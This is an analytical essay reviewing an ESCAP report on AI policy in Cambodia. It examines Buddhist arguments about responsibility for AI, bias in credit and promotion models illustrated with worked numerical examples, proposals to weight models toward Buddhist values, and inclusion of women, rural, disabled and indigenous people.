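In the five precepts, lay Buddhists undertake to abstain from killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and alcohol. Alcohol is included because it causes "negligence" (*Iti 74 Puttasutta*) or, in another translation, "heedlessness" (*Itivuttaka 74*). The Buddha often praised the opposite, heedfulness (*appamāda*), which means taking care over what one does.

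### The argument from intention

The report's central argument has four steps:

1. People are morally responsible for an act because of the intention behind it.
2. AI has neither consciousness (*viññāṇa*) nor intention.
3. AI therefore cannot be morally responsible for anything.
4. People therefore bear all the responsibility for what AI does.

The argument is useful against the common excuse that "the system decided". A bank manager who tells a customer this is blaming something that cannot take blame. Cheab Sambath, a doctor, and Kieth Rethy Chhem, a doctor and historian, make a similar point in *Buddhist Mind for AI Machines* (2025), a collection of essays they wrote with colleagues. They write that treating bias as a defect of the AI itself hides the human decisions that went into its data and design.

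But the fourth step does not follow from the third, because ruling out the machine does not guarantee that any person is responsible. It follows only if somebody is responsible for every harm AI does. The first step makes that harder to believe, since if responsibility depends on intention, nobody may be responsible for a harm that nobody intended. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn.

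UNESCO's Recommendation reaches the same conclusion without relying on a theory of consciousness. It asks governments to ensure that responsibility for an AI system can always be traced to a person or an organisation.

### A loan model that nobody meant to be unfair

Torquato Cruz and Srun warn that a credit model trained mainly on city customers could treat ordinary rural habits as signs of risk. Suppose a lender in Phnom Penh builds such a model, and it gives higher scores to people who buy mobile data every week because those customers tended to repay. A rice farmer who has never missed a payment buys plenty of data after the harvest but very little in the months before it. The model gives her a low score, and the lender rejects her and thousands of other creditworthy rural borrowers.

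None of the people involved meant to exclude farmers. The managers wanted more rural customers, their data scientist used the records she had, the foreign software supplier never saw a Cambodian application, and the loan officer followed the score. In *Intention*, Dharma Pearls' translation from the Chinese Buddhist canon, the Buddha teaches that an intentional deed is sure to bring its result, but an unintentional one is not. By this reasoning, the model is not to blame because it has no intentions, but that doesn't settle which of these people should answer to the farmer.

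The report says that responsibility is hard to assign when even a model's creators cannot fully explain its reasoning. It recommends impact assessments for high-risk uses and liability rules that divide responsibility between developers, the organisations that deploy AI and its users. These measures are sensible, but they do not depend on the argument about consciousness.

Kamma is also a poor basis for compensation. A Buddhist could hold that careless people will bear the results of their carelessness, and that four people can each be wholly to blame. But a court has to decide how much each of them pays, and the farmer needs her loan before planting.

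### Heedfulness and the duty of care

A Buddhist could reply that this reads *cetanā* too narrowly. In the Abhidhamma, the part of the Theravada scriptures that analyses the mind, intention is present in every moment of consciousness and directs the other mental factors, a role Chhem and colleagues describe as coordinating. On this view, the data scientist intended to release a model she had not tested on farmers, even though she did not intend to exclude them. Delusion is a root of harmful action, so ignorance is not automatically an excuse. In a commentary on a discourse about intention, Tan adds that latent tendencies can drive people who neither think nor plan. A manager who never wonders how villagers live might be an example.

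The monastic code, the Vinaya, is more practical because it had to deal with particular cases. Harvey (1999) finds in *Vinaya Principles for Assigning Degrees of Culpability* that knowledge, doubt, intention, carelessness and remorse can all affect how blameworthy a monk is. In one case, a monk sits on a seat without noticing a baby under a cloth, and the baby dies. He is not expelled, because he did not mean to kill, but the Buddha makes it an offence to sit down without checking the seat first.

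Testing the model on rural applicants before using it is the lender's equivalent of checking the seat. Once the first such failure is known, the next lender has much less excuse. A lender that keeps using the model after farmers complain knows about the harm, so it is no longer merely careless.

Some rules in the monastic code apply regardless of intent. A monk who drinks alcohol, for example, commits an offence even if he thought it was juice. The code also leaves room for judgement. *Rules & Determinations*, an essay on monastic training, describes how monks analyse misbehaviour that no existing rule quite covers and decide on a penalty. Buddhist tradition can therefore support liability for unintended harm, at least where checking is easy and the harm is serious.

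The principle of heedfulness still does not specify who should do the checking. Before launch, the lender could make the data scientist responsible for the test, a named manager for the decision to go ahead, and loan officers for hearing appeals. In October 2026, Hun Manet told graduates to learn to use AI but said "do not rely on it for decision", according to AKP's *Cambodian PM Calls for Responsible Use of AI, Warns Against Over-usage* (2026). A loan officer can follow that advice only if her employer gives her the time and authority to overrule a score.

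If an AI agent causes harm that no reasonable test would have revealed, blaming its developers seems unfair. The company could still owe compensation, as manufacturers in many countries do for defective products even without proof of fault. Saying that people bear "full" responsibility obscures the difference between deserving blame and owing compensation.

### Could AI have intentions?

The report presents the second step, that AI has neither consciousness nor intention, as core Buddhist doctrine. Early Buddhist texts do not discuss computers, so this claim has to be inferred. Chhem gives the fullest argument for it in "The Idea of Compassionate AI", a 2024 essay that the report cites and Chhem and colleagues reprint. He writes that consciousness depends on the living brain, whose water-based tissue changes as it learns. He concludes that AI, because it runs on dry silicon, cannot have experiences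 or moral understanding.

This is a claim about biology that Theravada doctrine does not obviously support. Traditional cosmology includes formless realms, where beings have minds but no bodies. Chhem would also have to explain which property of living tissue matters, because an AI model's parameters change during training too.

Cheab and Chhem also argue from non-self (*anattā*) that AI has no agency of its own. Buddhists analyse a person as a changing combination of body, feeling, perception, volition and consciousness, with no permanent self behind it. Cheab and Chhem describe AI as a similar combination of data, algorithms, hardware and human input. But people have no permanent self either, and Buddhists still hold them responsible. Cheab and Chhem therefore have to add that machines lack consciousness and volition, which is the point in dispute.

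Other Buddhists are less certain. In a conversation with scientists published in *Gentle Bridges* (1992), the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness could enter a computer if the physical and karmic conditions were right. The Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori argued in *The Buddha in the Robot* that robots have buddha-nature, the potential for awakening. Both men belong to Mahayana traditions, so a Theravada monk in Cambodia need not agree with them. Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher in Bangkok, works in a Theravada country. In *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), he proposes an ideal of "machine enlightenment", which combines technical and ethical excellence, and takes seriously the possibility that a machine might one day be a moral agent.

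The disagreement is not simply between Theravada and Mahayana Buddhists. In *Lessons from Buddhist ethics for AI* (Sangpo and Green, 2026), the Tibetan monk Geshe Lodoe Sangpo discussed compassion with an Oxford researcher. A summary by the Civic AI Network gives a view close to Chhem's, that AI may look compassionate but does not feel compassion.

Philosophers outside Buddhism are also divided. In 2023, David Chalmers estimated a less than 10 per cent chance that the language models of the time were conscious, and a much higher chance that their successors would be within a decade. Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to attribute aims to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. The AI agents of late 2026 easily meet that standard, but this alone would not give them *cetanā* (intention), which Buddhism treats as part of a conscious mind.

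Human responsibility for AI doesn't depend on whether AI has a mind. Under the monastic code, a monk who persuades someone else to kill is expelled, even though the killer has intentions of their own. The report would have a stronger argument if it held people responsible for the AI they build and use in either case. If AI were conscious, the precept against killing and the wider principle of non-harm might also protect it, but the report excludes this possibility by calling AI a tool.

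Peter Hershock, an American philosopher, has a different objection to the word "tool". In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), he argues that people can choose not to use a tool, but a technology changes how everyone lives and relates to others, including those who would rather not use it. The rice farmer never chose to have an AI model score her. On Hershock's view, the lender would be responsible for the kind of credit system it was helping to create, as well as for individual wrong scores.

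### Chhem and the Center for Buddhist AI Ethics

Much of the report's Buddhist thinking can be traced to Chhem, who founded and leads the Center for Buddhist AI Ethics at CamTech, a university in Phnom Penh. CamTech's *Center for Buddhist AI Ethics* dates the center to June 2023 and lists its aims as ethical development, education, research, policy advocacy and international work. According to a CamTech programme (2023), the center officially launched at a seminar on compassionate AI.

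Chhem is also a senior minister in the Cambodian government and chairs the advisory board of the national science council. In their preface, Chhem and colleagues credit Hul Seingheng, who supervised the report, with strong support for AI Forum Cambodia, the group from which the Center grew. The report's leading source on Buddhist ethics therefore has ties to the people who produced the report. Torquato Cruz writes that senior monastic scholars also took part in COPAI's session on Buddhism.

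Chhem wants developers to make AI simulate compassion, though he does not expect it to feel any. He recommends ethical rules in the software, training on imagined moral dilemmas, transparency, better awareness of context, obedience to the law and responses that imitate empathy. Only the last is unusual among AI guidelines, and it is risky. A lonely student may believe that a chatbot cares about her. Unless the chatbot makes clear that it does not, its imitation of empathy is hard to reconcile with the precept against lying.

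### Four states of mind as design advice

Buddhistdoor's feature from a 2024 conference, *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, notes that an inventory had listed 167 sets of AI guidelines by April 2020. A Buddhist set is worth adding if it would lead a developer to do something that UNESCO's principles would not.

The report starts with the four divine abidings (*brahmavihāra*), states of mind that Buddhists cultivate through meditation and daily practice. The first is loving-kindness (*mettā*), or unconditional goodwill. For AI, the report takes this to mean helpful systems that put people first and support their mental well-being, which adds little to UNESCO's concern for human dignity and well-being. A more useful idea comes from the fifth-century Buddhist scholar Buddhaghosa, who gave each of the four states a "near enemy", a fault that resembles it. For loving-kindness,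 the near enemy is attachment. The report warns that young Cambodians may become emotionally dependent on chatbots. A developer who took Buddhaghosa's warning seriously would check whether lonely users see their friends more often after a month with the app, and would count longer chats as a possible failure.

Compassion (*karuṇā*) is the wish to relieve suffering. It would affect which projects are chosen, whereas UNESCO's principles mostly concern how to carry them out. It would favour diagnosis in rural clinics or aids for disabled people over another shopping app. Hongladarom set a stricter test in a 2021 article for *MIT Technology Review*, arguing that facial recognition should be used only if it can be shown to reduce suffering or promote well-being, and that everyone's suffering counts. His test would consider the loan model's effects on the farmers it turned away as well as the customers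 it served.

Sympathetic joy (*muditā*) is pleasure in other people's success. The report applies it to open Khmer language models that other developers can build on. This is probably the most distinctive of the four pieces of advice and the most expensive to follow. UNESCO encourages governments to support open data and open-source software, but it does not ask company founders to be glad when rivals succeed with their models.

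The report interprets equanimity (*upekkhā*) as fairness, using the example of removing bias from a Khmer credit model. This is good advice, but UNESCO already gives it, and equanimity is an odd source for it. Buddhaghosa taught meditators to develop equanimity by reflecting that beings are the owners of their deeds. A complacent lender could conclude from this that a farmer was refused credit because of her own kamma. Buddhaghosa would probably have objected, since he called indifference the "near enemy" of equanimity, meaning a fault easily mistaken for it.

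The four states of mind leave a lot of room for interpretation, so two developers could follow them and build quite different products. In a talk in Singapore, Chhem (2025) associated compassion with minimising harm and sympathetic joy with inclusive benefit, which differs from the report's reading of both.

### The Eightfold Path for developers

The report then interprets each part of the Eightfold Path for people who develop AI.

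| Part of the path | Advice in the report | What it adds to UNESCO's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Right view | Know the limits of AI and the outlook in its training data | Giving Buddhist values more weight in models |
| Right intention | Build AI to benefit people, including their spiritual growth | Spiritual growth as a goal |
| Right speech | Make AI truthful, gentle and unifying | Gentle and unifying language |
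| Right action | Protect privacy, property and safety | Very little |
| Right livelihood | Avoid work on manipulation, surveillance or weapons | A personal duty to turn down jobs |
| Right effort | Keep removing bias and fixing security flaws | Very little |
| Right mindfulness | Think about side effects at every stage | Very little |
| Right stillness | Let AI free people's time for contemplation | A purpose for the time saved |

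Right livelihood is the most demanding principle. UNESCO opposes mass surveillance but mainly addresses governments, while the report asks individual engineers not to work on surveillance systems at all. The police may well want facial recognition to find people who run online scams, and the report doesn't explain whether a programmer could work on such a system if a judge had to approve each search.

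Right speech could cause trouble in practice. If villagers asked a public chatbot about a company that had taken their land, an answer in "unifying language" might leave out who took it. In the Pali scriptures, the Buddha says he will speak unwelcome words if they are true and beneficial, but only at the right time. A developer who followed that rule would put accuracy before harmony. This priority matters in Cambodia because the government has already claimed the power to block connections for the sake of social order.

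Under right stillness, usually translated as "right concentration", the report expresses the hope that automation will give people time for meditation and wisdom. But a garment worker whose job is automated is unlikely to spend her extra time meditating if she has also lost her wages.

### Generous AI and the COPAI code

ESCAP published a blog post called "Generous AI" in March 2025, and COPAI turned its idea into an ethical framework for volunteers. The framework treats developing AI as a form of kamma. People who give their time, skills or knowledge to build open and useful tools practise generosity (*dāna*) and earn merit (*puñña*), the good kamma that Cambodians traditionally earn by acts such as giving food to monks. Torquato Cruz calls this "digital merit-making" and suggests it could also attract investment in beneficial AI.

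The prospect of earning merit might motivate people to support AI projects, and UNESCO's principles offer no comparable motive. Cambodians already give money for pagodas and schools, and some might pay for recordings of spoken Khmer. But merit depends largely on the donor's intention, so a sincere donor could earn it by funding a farming chatbot that gives bad advice. Somebody else would still have to check the results. Organisations might also praise students' generosity instead of paying them for skilled work.

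The COPAI code of conduct adapts the five precepts:

- avoid projects that harm people or communities;
- respect intellectual property and privacy, and acknowledge all sources;
- act with professional integrity and communicate respectfully;
- take care with sensitive data and consider the effects on society;
- design AI for collective benefit.

The third commitment combines the precepts on sexual misconduct and lying, and the last has no direct counterpart among the five precepts. The third replaces the plain rule against lying with a call for integrity and respect, which is an odd omission given that AI can invent facts. The heedfulness commitment is the most useful for the loan model because it covers unintended harm. Anyone who knows UNESCO's principles would recognize most of the code, but it is short enough to remember and is addressed directly to the volunteer.

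The report's footnotes show that ChatGPT was used, but its section on method does not mention this. By contrast, the book by Chhem and colleagues discloses that they used ChatGPT and includes a log of prompts.

The published code has no complaints procedure or penalties. That may be enough for volunteers, who can leave, but it would not be enough for a bank. Torquato Cruz accepts that implementation and enforcement are the main challenge. He suggests that applicants for public grants or contracts explain in writing how their project will avoid harm and benefit people. An official could check those explanations a year later. For example, if a lender had promised to serve more farmers, the official could compare the number of rural loans before and after.

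### The three kinds of innovators

The report adapts a parable about three kinds of children, from *Itivuttaka* 74, to describe three kinds of innovators. The *atijāta* ("surpassing-born") innovator sets out to relieve suffering, perhaps by building good Khmer datasets. The *anujāta* ("equal-born") innovator follows the law and professional standards. The *avajāta* ("inferior-born") innovator is exploitative, malicious or negligent. Torquato Cruz and Srun want policymakers to encourage the first, require at least the standard of the second, and identify and sanction the behaviour of the third.

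The scripture compares children with their parents by whether each has taken refuge in the Buddha, his teaching and the monastic community, and keeps the five precepts. A child who surpasses their parents is a good child of bad parents. An equal child of good parents keeps the same precepts, so that child's conduct ranks no lower in the original. The report turned this comparison between generations into a scale of ambition, and it puts intention first, whereas the scripture lists conduct. Chhem had applied the same parable to AI differently, with a middle group that included people who do not develop AI but learn about its risks and use it responsibly.

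The new version has some value as a teaching tool. UNESCO's principles mostly describe what every developer should do, while the parable also describes doing more than that and gives it a name Cambodians may recognise. A university could ask students to place their own projects on the scale and defend their choice.

Using it to punish people is much harder. The lender wanted to bring credit to poor farmers, which seems to fit the highest category. But it also released a biased model without proper tests, and the report lists deploying biased AI "without due diligence" as an example of the lowest. That would put the lender in the same category as people who sell deepfakes to criminals. Any company could also claim to have good intentions.

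Courts punish people according to intention, which they infer from evidence such as emails, ignored warnings and attempts to hide a problem. But they need a defined offence first, and an official should not be able to fine a company for having an "inferior-born" character. Regulators could write a rule about conduct, such as a duty to test a credit model on rural applicants, and penalise any lender that broke it. Intention could then affect the size of the penalty, much as the monastic code treats carelessness and deliberate harm differently.

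### Giving Buddhist values more weight in AI models

Under right view, the report says that most AI models learn from data that reflects non-Buddhist worldviews. Its most controversial ethical proposal is "weighting" these models to give Cambodian and Buddhist values more influence, so that globally dominant narratives do not overwhelm those values.

There is some evidence for this kind of bias. Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) gave five OpenAI models questions from international surveys of values and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Those models are now old, and neither the study nor the report tested whether a model gives bad advice to a Cambodian Buddhist. But a chatbot could plausibly tell a young woman to put her career before her duty to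 her parents without saying that this is a moral judgement.

Developers could change the balance by repeating local documents during training. If local text makes up a share *p* of the training data and the developers want it to make up a share *s*, they have to repeat each local document *w* times:

*w* = *s*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*(1 − *s*)

To raise local text from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent of the training data, developers would have to use each document about 53 times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text up to four times works almost as well as adding new text, but that the benefit then fades. Developers could also reward answers that Cambodian reviewers prefer, or give the finished model written instructions. Tao and colleagues found that asking the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country brought them closer to that country's values in 71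 to 81 per cent of cases. Instructions take little effort to write, and anyone who controls the service can read and change them.

Someone would have to decide which values to add, and Buddhists disagree even about whether to use AI. The Digital Orientalist's *AI Ethics and the Humanities* (2025) reports that a post on SuttaCentral, a library of early Buddhist texts, called for the site to stay free of AI forever. Two other Buddhist organisations, 84000 and the Tsadra Foundation, are more open to AI and are working on guidelines. Hershock argues that AI exposes conflicts between values that people are unwilling to give up, and that resolving them requires people to improve how they relate to one another. If so, giving one tradition more weight would decide those conflicts in its favour before people had worked through them.

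Religious minorities have the most to lose from AI guided by Buddhist ethics. About 2 per cent of Cambodians are Muslims, most of them Cham, and there are smaller groups of Christians and indigenous people with their own beliefs. The constitution guarantees both freedom of belief and the special position of Buddhism. If a Cham pupil told a state school's AI tutor that her grandmother had died, it might suggest making merit at the pagoda. She could ignore the advice but not choose another tutor. A UN-backed court found in 2018 that the Khmer Rouge's persecution of the Cham for their religion had amounted to genocide, so some families might be wary of a state that teaches religious values through software.

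At a forum in Kyzyl, Russia, in August 2026, a Cambodian deputy minister for religious affairs proposed using AI to pass Buddhist knowledge to young people, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. An app for Buddhists who want to learn about their religion need not trouble anyone else, but building the same teaching into a general model that schools and ministries use would also affect people who aren't Buddhist.

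*Góc nhìn Phật giáo về AI* (Chhem, 2026), an essay published in Vietnamese, offers a possible reply by treating Buddhism as an intellectual and ethical tradition rather than a religion. People of any faith can use an argument about compassion, just as they can use one from Aristotle. But the report's guidance also refers to merit and spiritual growth, which a Muslim parent could reasonably regard as religious. Developers could avoid most of the objection by keeping only values that every faith accepts, such as compassion and honesty, but little in the model would be specifically Buddhist.

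Supporters could also rightly point out that no model is neutral, and that a Cham pupil already gets answers shaped by American or Chinese companies. This is a good reason to correct foreign bias, but it does not entitle the state to shape the answers however it likes. A government has a duty to treat its citizens' beliefs fairly, which a foreign company does not. Torquato Cruz considers other faiths too, and suggests using AI to find shared principles of tolerance in Buddhist, Hindu and Muslim texts. That might help people respect one another, but it would not settle how the tutor should answer a pupil where the religions differ.

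It would be better to add Cambodian facts and good Khmer to the training data for everyone, and leave religious guidance to settings that users choose. The tutor could then explain merit-making to any pupil who asked, and offer the Cham girl condolences without telling her to go to a pagoda. Before adopting such a model, a ministry could ask Buddhist, Muslim, Christian and indigenous reviewers to test it with the same questions about death, marriage and family duty, and then publish any answers that a group found disrespectful.

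## Inclusion and who benefits from AI

Under the heading of inclusion, ESCAP's report considers whether AI serves some parts of the population less well than others. For example, an AI tutor that gives a Cham pupil Buddhist advice serves her less well than her classmates. The report's method comes from the *Guidelines for Inclusive Technology and Innovation Policies for Sustainable Development* (ESCAP, 2020), which list eleven indicators under four questions for governments. ESCAP adapted the indicators from a 2018 study by Nesta, a British innovation foundation.

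| Question | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Does innovation policy aim at more than economic growth? | Goals such as health, equality and sustainability |
| Whose needs does innovation meet? | Support for solving society's problems; support for the particular needs of excluded groups |
| Who takes part? | Measures to involve excluded groups, poorer regions, low-productivity industries and civil society |
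| Who sets priorities and manages the results? | A wider say in priorities; a wider say in regulation; measures to reduce risks; measures to share the benefits fairly |

ESCAP set no minimum for any of the indicators, so a government could claim to have involved poorer regions after a single training course in Battambang.

Inclusion in this sense is broader than access or fairness. A farmer has access to a loan app if she has a phone and a signal and can read the screen. The app treats her fairly if she is as likely to get a loan as a city shopkeeper who is equally likely to repay. Inclusion also covers whether the developers considered farmers' needs and whether farmers had any say in how the app works. Consulting farmers doesn't guarantee fairness, since a bank could consult hundreds of them and still release a model that wrongly turns them down. A fair model could also come from a foreign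 company that has never met a farmer.

In the guidelines, ESCAP also accepts that innovation policy cannot end inequality on its own, and that taxes, education and rural infrastructure matter too.

### Who starts behind

Women make up 17 per cent of Cambodia's higher education students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, according to a 2023 UNICEF publication. Worldwide, women were 38.5 per cent of graduates in these subjects in 2021. Women also make up about 10 per cent of Cambodia's workforce in information and communications technology, but ESCAP gives no date for this figure, so comparing it with the share of students does not show how many women drop out before getting a job. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the low numbers. Torquato Cruz points out in the policy brief that Cambodian girls score higher than boys in reading and science in PISA, an international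 test for 15-year-olds.

By early 2025, 4G networks covered 93.2 per cent of the population, but connections outside Phnom Penh are often slow or unreliable. ESCAP estimates that about a third of Cambodians have basic digital skills, but the only source it cites is a 2024 publication on internet use by the website DataReportal. ESCAP does not break the figure down by sex, region or disability, so an official planning a course for rural women could not use it to decide whether to start with installing an app or writing chatbot prompts.

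Based on the 2019 census, ESCAP estimates that at least 4.9 per cent of Cambodians have disabilities. The World Health Organization estimates 16 per cent worldwide. Censuses tend to find fewer disabled people than detailed health surveys do, partly because many people with milder difficulties do not report them. A ministry that based its plans on the census figure would probably provide too little.

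### The "Generative AI for Gen Z" survey

Some young Cambodians are well ahead of these averages. The coding group Sisters of Code surveyed participants at British-funded workshops it ran with the training company IT Academy STEP. It found that 84 per cent of the students and 67 per cent of the teachers already used generative AI. The participants' main difficulty was knowing how to use AI well. Teachers mostly wanted help preparing materials, keeping pupils interested and doing paperwork.

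The workshops reached more than 400 people in Phnom Penh, Battambang and Siem Reap. Participants chose to attend, and few villagers could easily have joined them. In a United Nations Development Programme survey that ESCAP also cites, only about 20 per cent of respondents in 21 countries had used AI for health, work or education in the previous 30 days. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, but the gap is large enough to make the workshop figures a poor guide to Cambodia as a whole.

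ESCAP nevertheless wants to base a national AI literacy campaign on findings like these, because they show that people already use AI and need guidance. A campaign designed for the workshop participants would miss most of the people who lack basic digital skills. The government could add a few questions about AI to its regular household survey to find out what people in villages need.

Torquato Cruz draws a more hopeful conclusion from the workshops, where 51 per cent of the students were female. He argues that women take part about as often as men when training is accessible, local and relevant. Sisters of Code exists to teach girls to code, so its recruiting may explain the figure just as well. Still, the organisers filled half the places with women, a far higher share than in Cambodia's science degrees.

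### A promotion tool in a garment factory

ESCAP describes three uses of AI that could be unfair to Cambodians, but documents no cases of them in Cambodia. One is software that helps garment factories decide whom to promote.

Suppose a factory trains a model on ten years of its own promotions and uses it to choose line supervisors. If managers usually passed over women who had taken time off to look after a child, the model will learn to give lower scores to anyone with a gap in employment. Deleting the workers' sex from the data would not help, because the gaps would still be there.

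The usual check, comparing men's and women's scores, could easily miss the problem. Most garment workers are women, and those without children might score as well as the men. The factory would do better to compare workers with and without career breaks who have similar output and quality records.

Asking ESCAP's first question, about aims, reveals a more basic mistake. The factory wants good supervisors, but the model predicts whom managers used to promote. It would be better to train the model on how well past supervisors' teams performed, although those records cover only people who became supervisors. Workers could also help set the rules, for example by insisting that maternity leave count as service.

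Abandoning the software would not necessarily make promotions fairer, since the same managers would still make the decisions. An auditor can run a model on thousands of records and measure the penalty for a career break, which is much harder to measure in decisions a manager makes from memory.

### Credit scoring in town and country

The second case explains why a lender's model wrongly rejected the rice farmer. A lender could miss this kind of failure even if it checked the model's accuracy. In an invented example, 9,000 of 10,000 loan applicants live in cities and 1,000 in the countryside, and 80 per cent of each group would repay.

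| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 7,200 | 800 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 6,840 (95 per cent) | 480 (60 per cent) |
| Would not repay | 1,800 | 200 |
| Would not repay and get no loan | 1,440 (80 per cent) | 160 (80 per cent) |
| Correct decisions | 8,280 (92 per cent) | 640 (64 per cent) |

The model's overall accuracy is:

(8,280 + 640) ÷ 10,000 = 89.2 per cent

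The model's overall accuracy looks good, but it rejects 40 per cent of creditworthy rural applicants and only 5 per cent of creditworthy urban ones. The overall figure obscures this gap because nine out of ten applicants live in cities. ESCAP puts the rural share of Cambodia's population at around 78 per cent. If the lender's applicants matched that share, the same model would be right only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if the lender approved everyone.

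A manager looking at the lender's own records could also easily conclude that rural people are riskier, although the two groups of applicants are equally reliable. In the city, 360 of the 7,200 borrowers default, or 5 per cent. In the countryside, 40 of 520 do, or 7.7 per cent. The rural rate is higher only because the model refused so many rural applicants who would have repaid, and the lender never finds that out.

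To find out, the lender could make small loans to a random sample of the people the model refused. About two thirds of the rural borrowers would repay, compared with one fifth of the city borrowers. The lender would lose some money on the test, but it would gain customers.

Even this unfair model might help some farmers. If the lender previously refused everyone without a formal credit history, 480 creditworthy rural borrowers now have loans because of the model. ESCAP therefore has good reason to describe AI credit scoring as both a route to financial inclusion and a possible source of discrimination.

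However, more lending can harm borrowers. The rights group LICADHO has documented Cambodian families who sold land or went without food to repay small loans. A credit model would classify those loans as successes. A lender that took ESCAP's second question seriously would also ask how its borrowers managed to repay.

### Moderating posts in Khmer

The third case is social media, where companies use AI to find posts that break their rules and people to review some of them. ESCAP warns that AI filters struggle with slang, satire and posts that mix languages because they were trained on little Khmer. Outsourced reviewers may not understand the politics behind a joke. As a result, companies can leave up real threats and remove harmless posts.

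Women have particular reason to fear harmful posts that stay up. According to a 2024 report by a UN special rapporteur, which Torquato Cruz cites, 98 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and 99 per cent of the people in them were women or girls.

A stricter filter catches more abuse but also removes more harmless posts. Khmer speakers could check random samples of the posts a company removed and the posts it left up, and the company could publish both error rates beside those for English. The best AI models have become much better at Khmer, but a company that screens billions of posts has a strong incentive to use cheaper ones.

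Better language skills would not settle every dispute over content moderation. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened political opponents with violence in a speech streamed on Facebook. Reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook, at first found no violation. The company's policy specialists later decided the speech broke the rules but left it up as newsworthy. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions, overruled them and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

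The specialists had understood the speech, and the dispute was about who should decide, which is ESCAP's fourth question. Giving the decision to the Cambodian government would hardly have helped, because its leader gave the speech. Cambodian users would benefit more from appeals in Khmer and from independent reviewers who know the country.

### Disabled and indigenous people

The Cambodian Disabled People's Organization campaigns for inclusive design and assistive AI, according to ESCAP. A bank's chatbot that works with a blind customer's screen reader is an example of inclusive design. Assistive AI is built specifically for disabled people, like the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology's software, which turns Khmer text, including mathematics, into Braille. Torquato Cruz writes that the software cuts the time to produce a textbook from days to minutes and gives more than 1,000 visually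 impaired students timely access to learning materials. These figures come from the academy's own announcement of a prize. Braille readers could test the software by counting errors per page, especially in mathematics, where one wrong dot can change an answer.

Open Development Cambodia, an open-data group, wants AI to "serve indigenous voices". It supports indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that indigenous peoples should control data about themselves, and wants AI projects to obtain the consent of the communities they affect. In 2025 the training organisation VBNK taught local groups in Ratanakiri, a province with many indigenous people, to use AI for planning, translation and writing. Neither organisation is on the list of those consulted, so their positions appear only in ESCAP's summary.

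Indigenous communities' control over their data can conflict with open data. Torquato Cruz suggests using AI to digitise indigenous oral histories, and also recommends making local-language data freely reusable. If an elder recorded stories about her community's burial forest, the recording could help her grandchildren learn their language. But an open copy could also lead illegal loggers to the trees, and she could not withdraw copies people had already downloaded. The community could instead keep the recording and approve each use.

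Improving AI in Khmer will also do little for people who mainly speak indigenous languages such as Bunong or Tampuan. ESCAP (2018) listed indigenous and older people among the groups governments should prioritize. The new report's recommendation on inclusion mentions women, rural people, disabled people and small firms in traditional industries, but not indigenous or older people.

### Is frugal innovation second-rate?

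ESCAP's main answer to the shortage of money is frugal innovation, which means designing cheap, simple solutions to fit scarce resources. Its examples include small AI models, tools that work offline and chatbots on messaging apps that people already have. In a UNESCO survey that Torquato Cruz cites, only 11 per cent of Cambodian institutions had their own graphics processors, and 22 per cent rented them through the cloud. Projects that need a lot of computing power would therefore exclude most of these institutions.

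Poor people could end up with worse AI tools. ESCAP warns of a "two-tier skills pipeline", because students and small firms rely on free AI services while the better ones cost money. Small models have also done badly in Khmer tests. If a village clinic had to use one while a Phnom Penh hospital used the best model available, "frugal" AI would mean unequal care.

A service can be cheap to deliver without being poor in quality. A KHQR code printed on paper costs almost nothing, and rich and poor customers scan the same one. ChivCheat saves money by using Telegram instead of building its own app, but it answers cashew farmers using a model from one of the leading AI companies.

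ESCAP tends to associate frugality with small models that run on local computers. That made more sense in 2025 than it does now, because a cheap foreign cloud model can often give better answers in Khmer. Small offline models remain useful in places without a connection and for records that should not leave a clinic.

In an earlier paper, ESCAP distinguished innovation *for* the poor, meaning products designed for people on low incomes, from innovation *by* the poor themselves. An Indian network for grassroots inventors is working on the second kind and, according to Torquato Cruz, is developing an AI tool to search more than a million abandoned patents. A Cambodian mechanic could use a similar tool to find a design for a rice dryer and adapt it to local parts. People who build or choose their own tools can also more easily reject bad ones.

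### ESCAP's questions applied to its own report

The report does best on the question of aims, since it covers health, education and clean water as well as growth. It is weaker on measuring progress towards them. In 2018, at the Cambodian government's request, ESCAP proposed several measures of whether science policy was becoming more inclusive, as the guidelines record:

- the share of women among science and engineering students or among researchers;
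- technology centres, staff and services outside Phnom Penh;
- rice yields;
- the number of social enterprises and of businesses that serve or employ people on low incomes.

The new report's inclusion analysis gives a figure only for women students. ESCAP advises the government to set inclusion targets but does not suggest any numbers.

ESCAP gives most attention to Khmer speakers, farmers and small firms when it discusses whose needs AI should meet. This is a sensible priority because these groups include most Cambodians. But this part of the analysis contains no proposal specifically for disabled people.

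There is little evidence on participation. ESCAP says the online and hybrid sessions brought in more women but gives no figures, and Torquato Cruz lists the sessions as a measure to involve poorer regions. They must have helped students in the provinces, but they did little for people without internet access.

ESCAP also changed one of the indicators. The guidelines and the policy brief call for measures to involve "civil society", while the report says "development partners", a term that usually means foreign donors and aid agencies. ESCAP still mentions community groups in its explanation and elsewhere calls Cambodian civil society organisations "local development partners", so the change may only be in wording. But a ministry could now satisfy the indicator by working with a foreign aid agency.

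On governance, the report falls short of ESCAP's own standard. Under ESCAP's guidelines, governments should involve the people a policy is meant to help, not just question experts or publish a draft for comment. The list of those consulted includes no farmers' or garment workers' organisations.

ESCAP's work in Mongolia offers a better model. A study of the country's digital readiness found that herders struggled to afford mobile services and that migrants in the tent districts around the capital often lacked basic infrastructure, including electricity. The organisers then invited people from those districts to discuss the national digital strategy. Cambodia could similarly consult garment workers before a factory buys software for deciding promotions, or farmers before a state bank adopts a credit model.

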